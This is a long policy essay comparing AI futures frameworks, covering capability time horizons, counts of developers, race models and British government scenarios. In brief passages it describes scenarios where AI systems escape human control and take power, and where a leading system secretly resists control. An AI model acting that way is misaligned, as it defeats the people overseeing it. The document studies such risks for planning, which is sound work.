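AI can be better than experts at one task and worse than a child at another that seems easier. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared time horizons in several fields. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, they ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

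An ability that doubles every four months takes about 21 months to reach today's leading level if it is 40 times behind, and about 27 months if it is 100 times behind. Computer use would therefore lag roughly two years behind software. METR found that Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, so the gap between driving and software was widening.

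A transport ministry and a financial regulator could therefore both expect "high capability by 2030" and need very different plans. Nine indicators describe this difference better than a single score, but with five levels each, they have almost two million combinations. A practical compromise is to keep one general score for the shared scenarios and let each department add the one or two abilities that matter most to its policies.

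Developers can improve an ability more easily when a computer can check the answers, because reinforcement learning needs many quick judgements of success. A computer can quickly test a program, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was wise or a social worker's decision was right. AI may remain weaker at such work for longer, although some of the gap could close as developers find better ways to train judgement.

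### From capability to use

Benchmark results can overstate how useful a system is at work. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, AI agents wrote code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The tests covered only part of what the job required, and a time horizon based on automatic scoring has the same weakness.

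The most capable system may also be unavailable to the public. The Centre for Future Generations counts models that developers use only internally when it records the largest training run, whereas METR's regular time horizons cover public models. Officials need a measure of public models to know what criminals can do, but if they are worried about a company automating its own research, they need one that includes internal models and have to rely on what the company discloses.

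A publicly available AI system may take years to affect an organisation. In Slow Burn, unclear legal liability, public opposition and unreliable software limit how much autonomy organisations give to AI. The gap between what AI can do and what organisations use it for can also close while capability stands still, because companies keep finding new uses for systems they already have. A scenario with no further progress in AI could therefore include considerable disruption at work.

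### Why speed fixes capability at a given date

If the task length doubles at a steady rate, its value after *t* months is

L × 2^(t/d)

where *L* is the length at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours in the British report amounts to about 7.5 doublings in the 23 months to February 2026. The doubling time was therefore about three months, close to the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024.

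The table starts from a task length of 12 hours in February 2026 and applies three doubling times over the 58 months to December 2030. One is seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and another is 14 months, which is half that pace. The last column shows how much task length grows during a nine-month safety review, such as the one in the licensing plan described earlier.

| Doubling time | Task length in December 2030 | Equivalent in full-time work | Growth during a nine-month review |
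|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 210 hours | five weeks | 1.6 times |
| 7 months | about 3,700 hours | nearly two years | 2.4 times |
| 3 months | about 8 million hours | about 4,000 years | 8 times |

The bottom row is not a sensible prediction. Nobody could time a person on a 4,000-year task, and very large projects usually consist of smaller tasks that many people can do at once, which METR would not count as one long task. Long before 2030, the time horizon would either have stopped growing at this rate or stopped being a useful measure. The other two rows are easier to imagine, but they also extend a measure based mostly on software tasks far beyond the range METR considers reliable.

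The calculation still shows how speed and capability depend on each other. Once an analyst has chosen the starting point and the doubling time, the formula determines the task length in December 2030. An analyst who then picks a capability for that date separately will often contradict those choices. For example, a doubling time of 14 months is compatible with two-year tasks by 2030 only if progress speeds up along the way, in which case "slow" no longer describes it accurately.

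Hua and Belfield can treat speed and capability as separate variables because they don't tie capability to a date. Slow development can still lead to transformative AI eventually, and fast development can stop early. This separation is useful for asking how each variable would affect competition law enforcement, but less useful for an official who has to decide what to fund by 2030.

The Government Office for Science and the OECD avoid the contradiction by combining speed and capability into a single trajectory. But a trajectory to 2030 doesn't necessarily show how fast AI will be changing by then. Two futures could both have AI that handles five-week tasks in December 2030. In one, doubling times have been lengthening, and a nine-month review is still useful when it finishes. In the other, progress was slow until 2029 and then accelerated so sharply that the review is out of date before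 it finishes.

A framework for policies with a deadline could therefore use capability at the deadline as one variable and the trend in doubling times around that date as another. Inputs would explain each combination. Scarce chips, for example, could lengthen doubling times, and automated research could shorten them. The two variables would not be fully independent, since very capable AI is more likely to speed up research. But all the main combinations would be possible, because a chip shortage could slow progress even when AI was highly capable, and a new algorithm could speed up progress from a modest level.

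## The number of AI developers and the relations between them

Equally capable AI creates different problems depending on who has it. If one company has the best system, a government can deal with that company, but an agreement with one company achieves little if forty have systems nearly as good. Relations between developers also matter, because a company that fears losing to a rival may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

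### Counting developers

Any count of AI developers needs a threshold for inclusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) in 37 countries. The survey counted programmes that aimed to build AGI, regardless of their progress.

Counting the developers whose systems are comparable to the leader's is more useful for most policies, but the result depends on how long a lag the analyst allows. Suppose three American companies are within two months of one another, two Chinese companies are seven and nine months behind, and a French company is eleven months behind. The frontier has three companies from one country if the limit is three months, and six companies from three countries if it is twelve. Analysts could therefore describe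 the same situation as an American monopoly or a six-way race.

The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, a developer a year behind the leader can automate tasks only one-sixteenth as long. If it doubles every 14 months, that developer can automate tasks more than half as long.

A simple count also treats a giant and a small company as equals. The *effective number of actors* corrects for this:

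1 / (sum of the squared shares)

The sum of squares is the same measure of concentration that competition authorities use when they review mergers. The shares below are invented.

| Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.66 | 1.5 |

Analysts still have to decide whether to count companies or countries. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. If the remaining 20% is spread across many countries, the effective number of countries is about two. If five American companies split the 70% equally and every other company were small, the effective number of companies would be about ten.

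Which developers to count depends on the danger. A low effective number is reassuring only if small developers can't do much harm. If any group with a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, analysts should count every such group, even one with 1% of the computing power.

### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) uses the number of developers as one of the two axes of its framework. It combines two degrees of centralisation with four outcomes for the power of states.

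| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several developers** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads.* The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. | *Cold War 2.* China catches up, and the US loses its economic and military edge. | *The Wild Frontier.* AGI is cheap, and governments can't keep it from companies, criminals or radicals. | *The Corked Bottle.* An accident leads to a treaty, which the US and China both secretly evade. |
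| **One leader** | *The New '90s.* Washington controls development, and rivals are more than a year behind. | *Authoritarian Advantage.* China benefits from surveillance and robotics, while the US struggles with unemployment and unrest. | *The AGI Coup.* AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing.* China fears permanent weakness and considers military action, perhaps against Taiwan. |

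Pavel and colleagues reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers, former policymakers and other specialists. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their probability.

Pavel and colleagues regard centralisation as perhaps the most important factor. If AGI requires enormous data centres, only rich states and companies can build it, and one of them may gain a lasting advantage. If AGI is cheap, smaller groups can have it too, and states lose power to them. *Cold War 2* and *The Wild Frontier* differ largely in how much AGI costs. They also chose centralisation because the US government can influence it, for instance through export controls on chips.

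However, the grid can't show how much centralisation matters, because each row contains all four outcomes by design. Other assumptions determine the outcome. For example, *The New '90s* assumes that AI finds security flaws more easily than it fixes them, so Washington takes control. In the coalition scenario, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, so the government lets it spread among allies.

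The rows are also very broad. *Cold War 2* has two main developers and *The Wild Frontier* could have thousands, yet they share a row. *The AGI Coup* is in the one-leader row, although it begins with several companies racing. To isolate the effect of the number of developers, an analyst would have to compare, for example, a scenario with two developers to one with fifty, while keeping the cost and safety of AI the same.

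Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but treated it as part of the first two. A government in Brazil or Norway would probably want to treat it as a separate outcome.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who previously built AI systems for the US government, proposed a different framework in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The framework is based on three questions with two answers each: whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", with limits and uneven abilities; whether it is hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough; and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on using and copying AI.

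| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project, and seek limits with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a long lead responsibly and slow down for safety |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for AI that spreads everywhere |
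| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and industry for a long contest |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default |

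The number of leading countries isn't an axis here, but it largely follows from the other answers. If catching up is hard and China isn't racing, the United States leads alone. If catching up is easy and China is racing, several countries may soon have similar systems. This improves on a single axis for centralisation because it distinguishes a country that can't reach the frontier from one that has chosen not to try.

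The framework doesn't record why catching up is easy, but officials would need to know the reason to decide whether to keep American export controls in World 3. The controls would be nearly useless if China had its own supply of advanced chips. If China instead relied on theft or on *distillation* (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), Sullivan and Feldman think the controls could still buy time.

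Worlds 2 and 4 may also be temporary. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would probably "flip into racing mode overnight". That could turn these worlds into Worlds 1 and 3 just when the difference mattered most.

Sullivan and Feldman's framework mostly treats the United States as one actor, although its leading AI developers are private companies that compete with one another. They acknowledge that these companies' incentives don't always match the country's interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have reasons to race one another if China stopped racing.

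### Kinds of actors and kinds of relations

An actor can be a company, a state or a mixture, such as a company under close government direction. Actors of every kind can compete or cooperate. Hua and Belfield combine the type of actor and the relations between actors in one variable, but separating them makes it easier to see which policies apply.

| | Competing | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Companies release systems early to win customers | Companies agree on common safety tests |
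| **States** | Two armed forces develop AI in secret | A treaty limits training and allows inspections |
| **Mixed** | Each government backs a national champion | Governments and companies run a joint project |

A competition authority can fine companies for making an illegal agreement, but it can't fine foreign armies. A treaty can restrain states, but it binds companies only if governments enforce it at home.

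Actors can also cooperate on one subject and compete on another. Two companies might share methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in their models while each tries to release the next model first. In *The Corked Bottle*, the United States and China sign a treaty but continue the development it restricts. "Cooperating" is therefore too vague a value for a stress test unless the analyst specifies who is cooperating, on what, and whether anyone can verify it.

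### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how the number of developers and the hostility between them affect safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses its level of precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

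A team receives:

- 1 if its own AI succeeds;
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds;
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

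s = μ / (en)

If this value is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to *μ* = 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

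| Probability of disaster | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model and can also make the teams better off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to promises to share enormous AI profits, gives a formula for a team's expected payoff. For two teams that know each other's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises that payoff from 0.29 to 0.58, because the AI is safer and losing is less bad.

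More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 6 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Information about rivals is dangerous when two teams are nearly level, because the leader then has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But it can reduce risk if enmity is low and capability matters little, so sharing information is not a reliable safety policy in itself.

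These results depend on strong simplifications. The team with the best score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and no team can leave the race, merge with a rival or make an enforceable agreement. All the teams also feel the same enmity towards one another, whereas in reality an American company probably fears a Chinese military project more than it fears another American company.

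### Luck, secrecy and careless losers

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model but included only two states. They call the influence of a lead on the result *decisiveness*. If one state's score, after subtracting precautions, is 0.2 higher than the other's, that state wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20.

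Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because even a small sacrifice of safety can then change the result. When luck matters more, states have less reason to make that sacrifice. Decisiveness also changes what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. States that know each other's capability may learn that the race is hopelessly unequal and both relax, or that it is close and both cut corners. In one example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

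Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States learned the truth by 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A company's boasts about an unreleased AI system could similarly alarm its rivals. But ignorance explains only the beginning of the missile buildup, because the United States knew it was ahead and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

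A state that loses the race can also cause a disaster if it is careless. If both states test dangerous technology during the race, each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. This version of the race fits AI better than one in which only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because several companies already deploy powerful systems, though none has won.

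According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, a larger lead raises risk when competitors are bitter enemies and lowers it when they are milder rivals. A framework with a variable for the leader's advantage therefore also needs one for enmity between competitors.

Other researchers model teams that choose repeatedly instead of once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development costs more and is slower at every step, and the risk falls mainly on the team that takes it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a team's carelessness and reject its product. Governments could raise that chance through inspections or whistleblower protections, even if they couldn't change the number of teams.

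*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the pattern. The participants had much less at stake than an AI company's board, but the result supports the idea that a trailing developer deserves close attention.

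### Limits on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast companies develop AI, not how many precautions they take. In the paper, each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on more capable AI. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy every company's future profits, but each company considers only its own loss.

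In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months.

| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 81% |
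| Three companies under a common rule | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it. The common rule is also extreme because it would leave 0.06% of computing power for research on more capable AI, which is close to a pause.

The model's central assumption is that safety research makes later systems safer, so delay gives researchers time to learn. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. Two people could therefore agree about how companies compete and still disagree about a slowdown, because only one of them expects safety research to succeed.

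Gan also tests a requirement that each company spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%. The risk from racing falls from 75% to about 54%, and would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster. A single company slowing down helps much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only partly or not at all.

### Whether racing pays

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose a country scores 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only its rival races. Whatever its rival does, the country scores one point more by racing than by holding back.

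If each racer also creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 points each, racing alone gives 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing too gives −1, while holding back gives −0.5. A country should then hold back whether or not its rival races, so the dilemma no longer exists.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case without relying on particular numbers. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. But governments act on the danger they perceive. If Beijing thought the shared danger was small, it would still see a prisoner's dilemma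 and choose accordingly, even if Washington disagreed. Perceived danger is therefore a useful variable for a framework, and governments can influence it by sharing evidence.

### Whether fewer developers are safer

The simplest argument for fewer developers is that each one is another chance for something to go wrong. If every developer had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3% with three developers and about 52% with 72. The least careful developer also matters more than the average one, since it may gain speed by ignoring safety.

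In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry particularly that the spread of capable AI would help rogue actors launch cyberattacks or create dangerous viruses. A government can inspect three data centres more easily than three thousand, and three companies can negotiate a safety agreement more easily than fifty. A clear leader may also have time to be careful. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the greatest danger is a tight race in which democracies and authoritarian states are both too frightened to slow down.

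A lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to improve safety, but the leader might instead build something still more powerful. A large lead could also frighten a rival into attacking, as in *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, so a policy that lowers the risk of an accident could raise the risk of war. In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising, noting that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while no other country had them.

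The nuclear comparison is a good argument against a monopoly on weapons but a weak one for having many AI developers. Fear of retaliation can stop a government from using a weapon, but it can't prevent an accident and may not deter a small group that nobody can identify. Going from one cautious developer to two could make war less likely, while increasing the number from two to fifty would mainly add opportunities for accidents and misuse.

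In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The model covers the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, but it leaves out foreign rivals and the danger that criminals use published methods. Open publication could make loss of control less likely but biological attacks more likely.

### Whether concentration endangers liberty

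Rulers have always needed other people to keep them in power. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer people. In *Authoritarian Advantage*, Pavel and colleagues describe governments that identify and repress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. AI could also give dictators more accurate information than their subordinates do, who tend to tell them what they want to hear.

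The danger also exists in democracies. In *The New '90s*, the US government directly controls the most advanced AI and decides who may use it. Pavel and colleagues assume that suitable governance prevents abuse, but a later government might weaken that governance. If no competing developer existed, citizens would have few ways to resist.

Dispersed AI can also threaten liberty. In *The Wild Frontier*, states struggle to contain companies, criminals and radicals that have powerful systems. People who fear attack may accept surveillance they would otherwise reject, so a failure to control the spread of AI could increase state power. A single developer under independent courts, a free press and an elected legislature might be less dangerous to liberty than five developers who all obey the same ruler.

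Analysts concerned about liberty should therefore count the independent institutions that could refuse an order or expose an abuse, not just the companies that train models. They should also distinguish who develops AI from who can use it. Three companies could build every frontier system while millions of people and thousands of organisations had access on equal terms. This would keep the number of dangerous laboratories low without giving one group sole use of the technology, provided that neither the companies nor the government could easily cut off their critics.

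### The position in late 2026

A small group of American companies leads AI development. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked Google's model third in November 2026, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The best Chinese models are some months behind. If the frontier includes only models within three months of the leader, it probably contains one country, and if the limit is twelve months, it contains two.

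The gap in computing power looks larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The short lag between models suggests that catching up is fairly easy, but the shortage of chips suggests that overtaking would be hard. The two values on Sullivan and Feldman's second axis don't distinguish catching up from overtaking.

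Relations between the American companies are also mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support fits the models, in which companies may race even when all would prefer a common limit. But a limit could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's more detailed November plan "regulatory capture".

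On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster, although the audits could reduce risk in other ways.

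On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, although both had signed the American accord. The United States and China did not sign either. An analyst describing relations between developers in late 2026 could reasonably record some cooperation on safety checks but no binding agreement on the speed of development.

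## Combining variables into a small set of scenarios

Every added variable multiplies the number of possible scenarios, so even a few variables produce too many to study. Hua and Belfield's five variables have 18 values in total, which form 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Spending an hour on each would take an official about twelve working weeks.

Analysts can avoid examining every combination of variables by judging each variable separately, keeping only two variables, discarding combinations whose values contradict one another, or drawing a diagram of how the variables affect one another. Many AI frameworks use more than one of these methods.

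### Judging one variable at a time

In their Verfassungsblog article, Hua and Belfield asked how well competition law would work under each value of a variable, "all else being equal". They therefore needed roughly 18 judgements, one per value, rather than one for each of the 486 combinations.

The shortcut is safe if the effect of one variable doesn't depend on the others. In the review of scenario methods for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke objects that it often does depend on them. Someone might prefer alignment to be easy and advanced AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five. But if alignment were easy, AI could be so beneficial that five years would be better. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

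| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI arrives in 5 years** | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| **AI arrives in 20 years** | +6 | −5 | +0.5 |

Delay helps a great deal if alignment is hard, but makes the outcome four points worse if alignment is easy. An analyst who looked only at timing would see the averages and recommend delay. A government would want to know about this difference before it passed a law to slow AI down, because it might then pay for research into how hard alignment is.

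Katzke accepts that a few scenarios may be enough for a single organisation or area of policy, and gives Hua and Belfield's work as an example. This is only partly convincing, because a narrow question leaves fewer variables that matter, but those variables can still interact. For instance, ordering a dominant company to transfer compute to a rival is much less useful when development is fast, since the rival may have gone out of business before the order takes effect. A single leading developer is easy for regulators to target unless its AI is good enough to hide what it is doing.

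Five variables form only ten pairs, so Hua and Belfield could have looked for the main interactions without going through all 486 combinations.

### Keeping only two axes

Katzke estimates that people can reason directly through every combination of at most about four to six variables, depending on how many values each has. Some frameworks use only one. The AI company Anthropic has used the difficulty of making AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values. The economist Anton Korinek has used the arrival of AGI, which could come in about five years, in about 20, or not within any period that matters for current plans. Katzke combines these two variables into a grid of nine scenarios.

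A grid of four scenarios fits on one page, and an official can remember all of it, but each scenario also needs values for the variables that aren't on an axis. Suppose the axes are the speed of progress and the number of developers. The writer of the scenario with fast progress and many developers also has to decide whether the systems are safe and whether governments cooperate. If only that scenario has unsafe systems, and a licensing plan fails only there, readers can't tell whether the speed, the number of developers or the unsafe systems caused the failure. The writer can prevent this by keeping the other variables the same in all four scenarios, or at least by listing their values.

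### Ruling out contradictions

In morphological analysis, the method that Norwegian defence planners used, analysts keep all the variables and look for inconsistent pairs of values. They check pairs because there are far fewer pairs than full combinations, and because one inconsistent pair rules out every combination that contains it.

Hua and Belfield did not use this method, but their framework is a good example for it. Katzke describes their last variable, which has six values, as really two variables. These are most naturally read as three kinds of actor (companies, states, or a mixture) and two relations between them (competing or cooperating). Splitting the variable this way gives 120 pairs of values to check. Suppose an analyst rejects just two of them.

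| | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | | 486 |
| No fast development with lower capability | 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 | 432 |
| No competition when there is only one actor | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, of which 9 have already gone | 360 |

Nine combinations belong to both groups, and all of them have fast development, lower capability and one competing actor. They differ only in their key input and kind of actor, with three options for each.

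Both rejections are open to question. Fast development contradicts low capability only if the scenario is set at a particular date. A single actor has no equal to compete with, but it may still try to stay ahead of weaker rivals. It has no equal to cooperate with either, so an analyst should read the remaining single-actor combinations as involving neither competition nor cooperation.

Rejecting a single pair of values removes many combinations at once, so a mistake can have a large effect. If the two variables have three possible values each, rejecting one pair of values removes a ninth of all combinations. In a framework with 15 million combinations, one mistaken rejection removes about 1.7 million possible futures. Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three values when any two of them are compatible.

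Even after a careful analyst rules out inconsistent combinations of variables, too many usually remain. A minister cannot consider 360 scenarios in a briefing, so someone has to choose among the consistent ones.

### Drawing causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. For example, an arrow might lead from a chip shortage to slower progress, and another from slower progress to more time for safety research. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect. If no arrow leads from the chip shortage to time for safety research, the shortage affects that time only by slowing progress.

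Clarke and colleagues' *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) applies this approach to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, then reviewed the literature and consulted experts. According to Katzke, the resulting model has 26 main variables, each with its own more detailed model. The project's series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, describes turning the map into software that can take probability estimates.

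A diagram with probabilities is often a *Bayesian network*, in which the probability of each variable's value depends on the values of its direct causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends these networks for complex chains of causes and for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. They can also greatly reduce the number of probabilities an analyst has to estimate. If Clarke and colleagues' 26 variables had two values each, they would form about 67 million combinations. If each variable also had at most three direct causes, an analyst would need at most 26 × 8 = 208 probabilities to calculate the probability of any combination.

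An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one variable and follow its effects through the diagram. With written scenarios, the analyst has to work out the effects again for each one. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends causal maps because they show interactions between risks that scenario analysis tends to neglect.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on the diagram being right. Katzke calls the method fragile and doubts that a simple chart of causes can capture something as complex and unprecedented as AI risk. Feedback loops are particularly hard to represent. One map in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* shows ineffective regulation reducing public support for new regulation, which could make regulation weaker still. An ordinary Bayesian network can represent such a loop only if the analyst divides it into separate time periods.

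Adding probabilities also brings back the problem that led people to use scenarios. If experts can't agree on the odds, 208 precise numbers may give a false impression of knowledge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that research on catastrophic AI risk still mostly deals with uncertainty through narratives and multiple scenarios, and this problem may be why. A diagram without numbers is still useful for finding contradictions. Analysts who disagree about an arrow can draw two versions and check whether the policy works in both.

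### The British reduction from 32 to five

The Government Office for Science began its 2023 scenarios with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five variables, each with two extreme values. This step reduced the number of possible combinations far more than any other, from about 134 million, if each uncertainty had taken two values, to 32.

Grouping variables means assuming that they change together. At the "open access" end of one combined variable, small companies and open-source projects have a larger role, models need less computing power, and chips and data are plentiful. This excludes a future in which chips are plentiful but only three companies build advanced AI. Officials knew that the two-ended scales were unrealistic and put more detail back when they wrote the narratives.

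They then tested each extreme against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Rejecting one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, so a few rejections were enough to reduce the list to 13. The methodology chapter doesn't name the rejected pairs, so an outsider can't tell whether officials considered a particular pair impossible or just unlikely. That distinction matters when the purpose is to prepare for surprises.

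Finally, experts voted on the 13 to help identify five that were diverse and interesting. Voting is an unreliable way to get a diverse set, because two similar scenarios can both be popular. This seems to have happened in 2023, when *Unpredictable Advanced AI* and *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge* overlapped so much that officials merged them three years later. The office had also decided to leave out largely benign futures, which limited the experts' choice.

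The 2026 set is mostly a thorough revision of those five, with one new scenario in place of the one lost in the merger. The Government Office for Science describes these futures for 2030:

- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows after 2028 and the AI market falls. Organisations use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and most jobs survive.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows, but freely available models nearly match the best private ones. Businesses benefit, and so do criminals.
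- **Augmented Growth.** AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies supply most users and unemployment reaches recession levels.
- **Take-Off.** AI outperforms experts at nearly everything. The United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

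Officials scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six variables. A high score for labour displacement means that AI replaces many workers.

| | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI Wild West | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
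| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Six variables with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so the scores are best read as rough descriptions of five chosen stories. They are also not entirely consistent, since Slow Burn scores 2 for access in an annex but 3 in the narrative.

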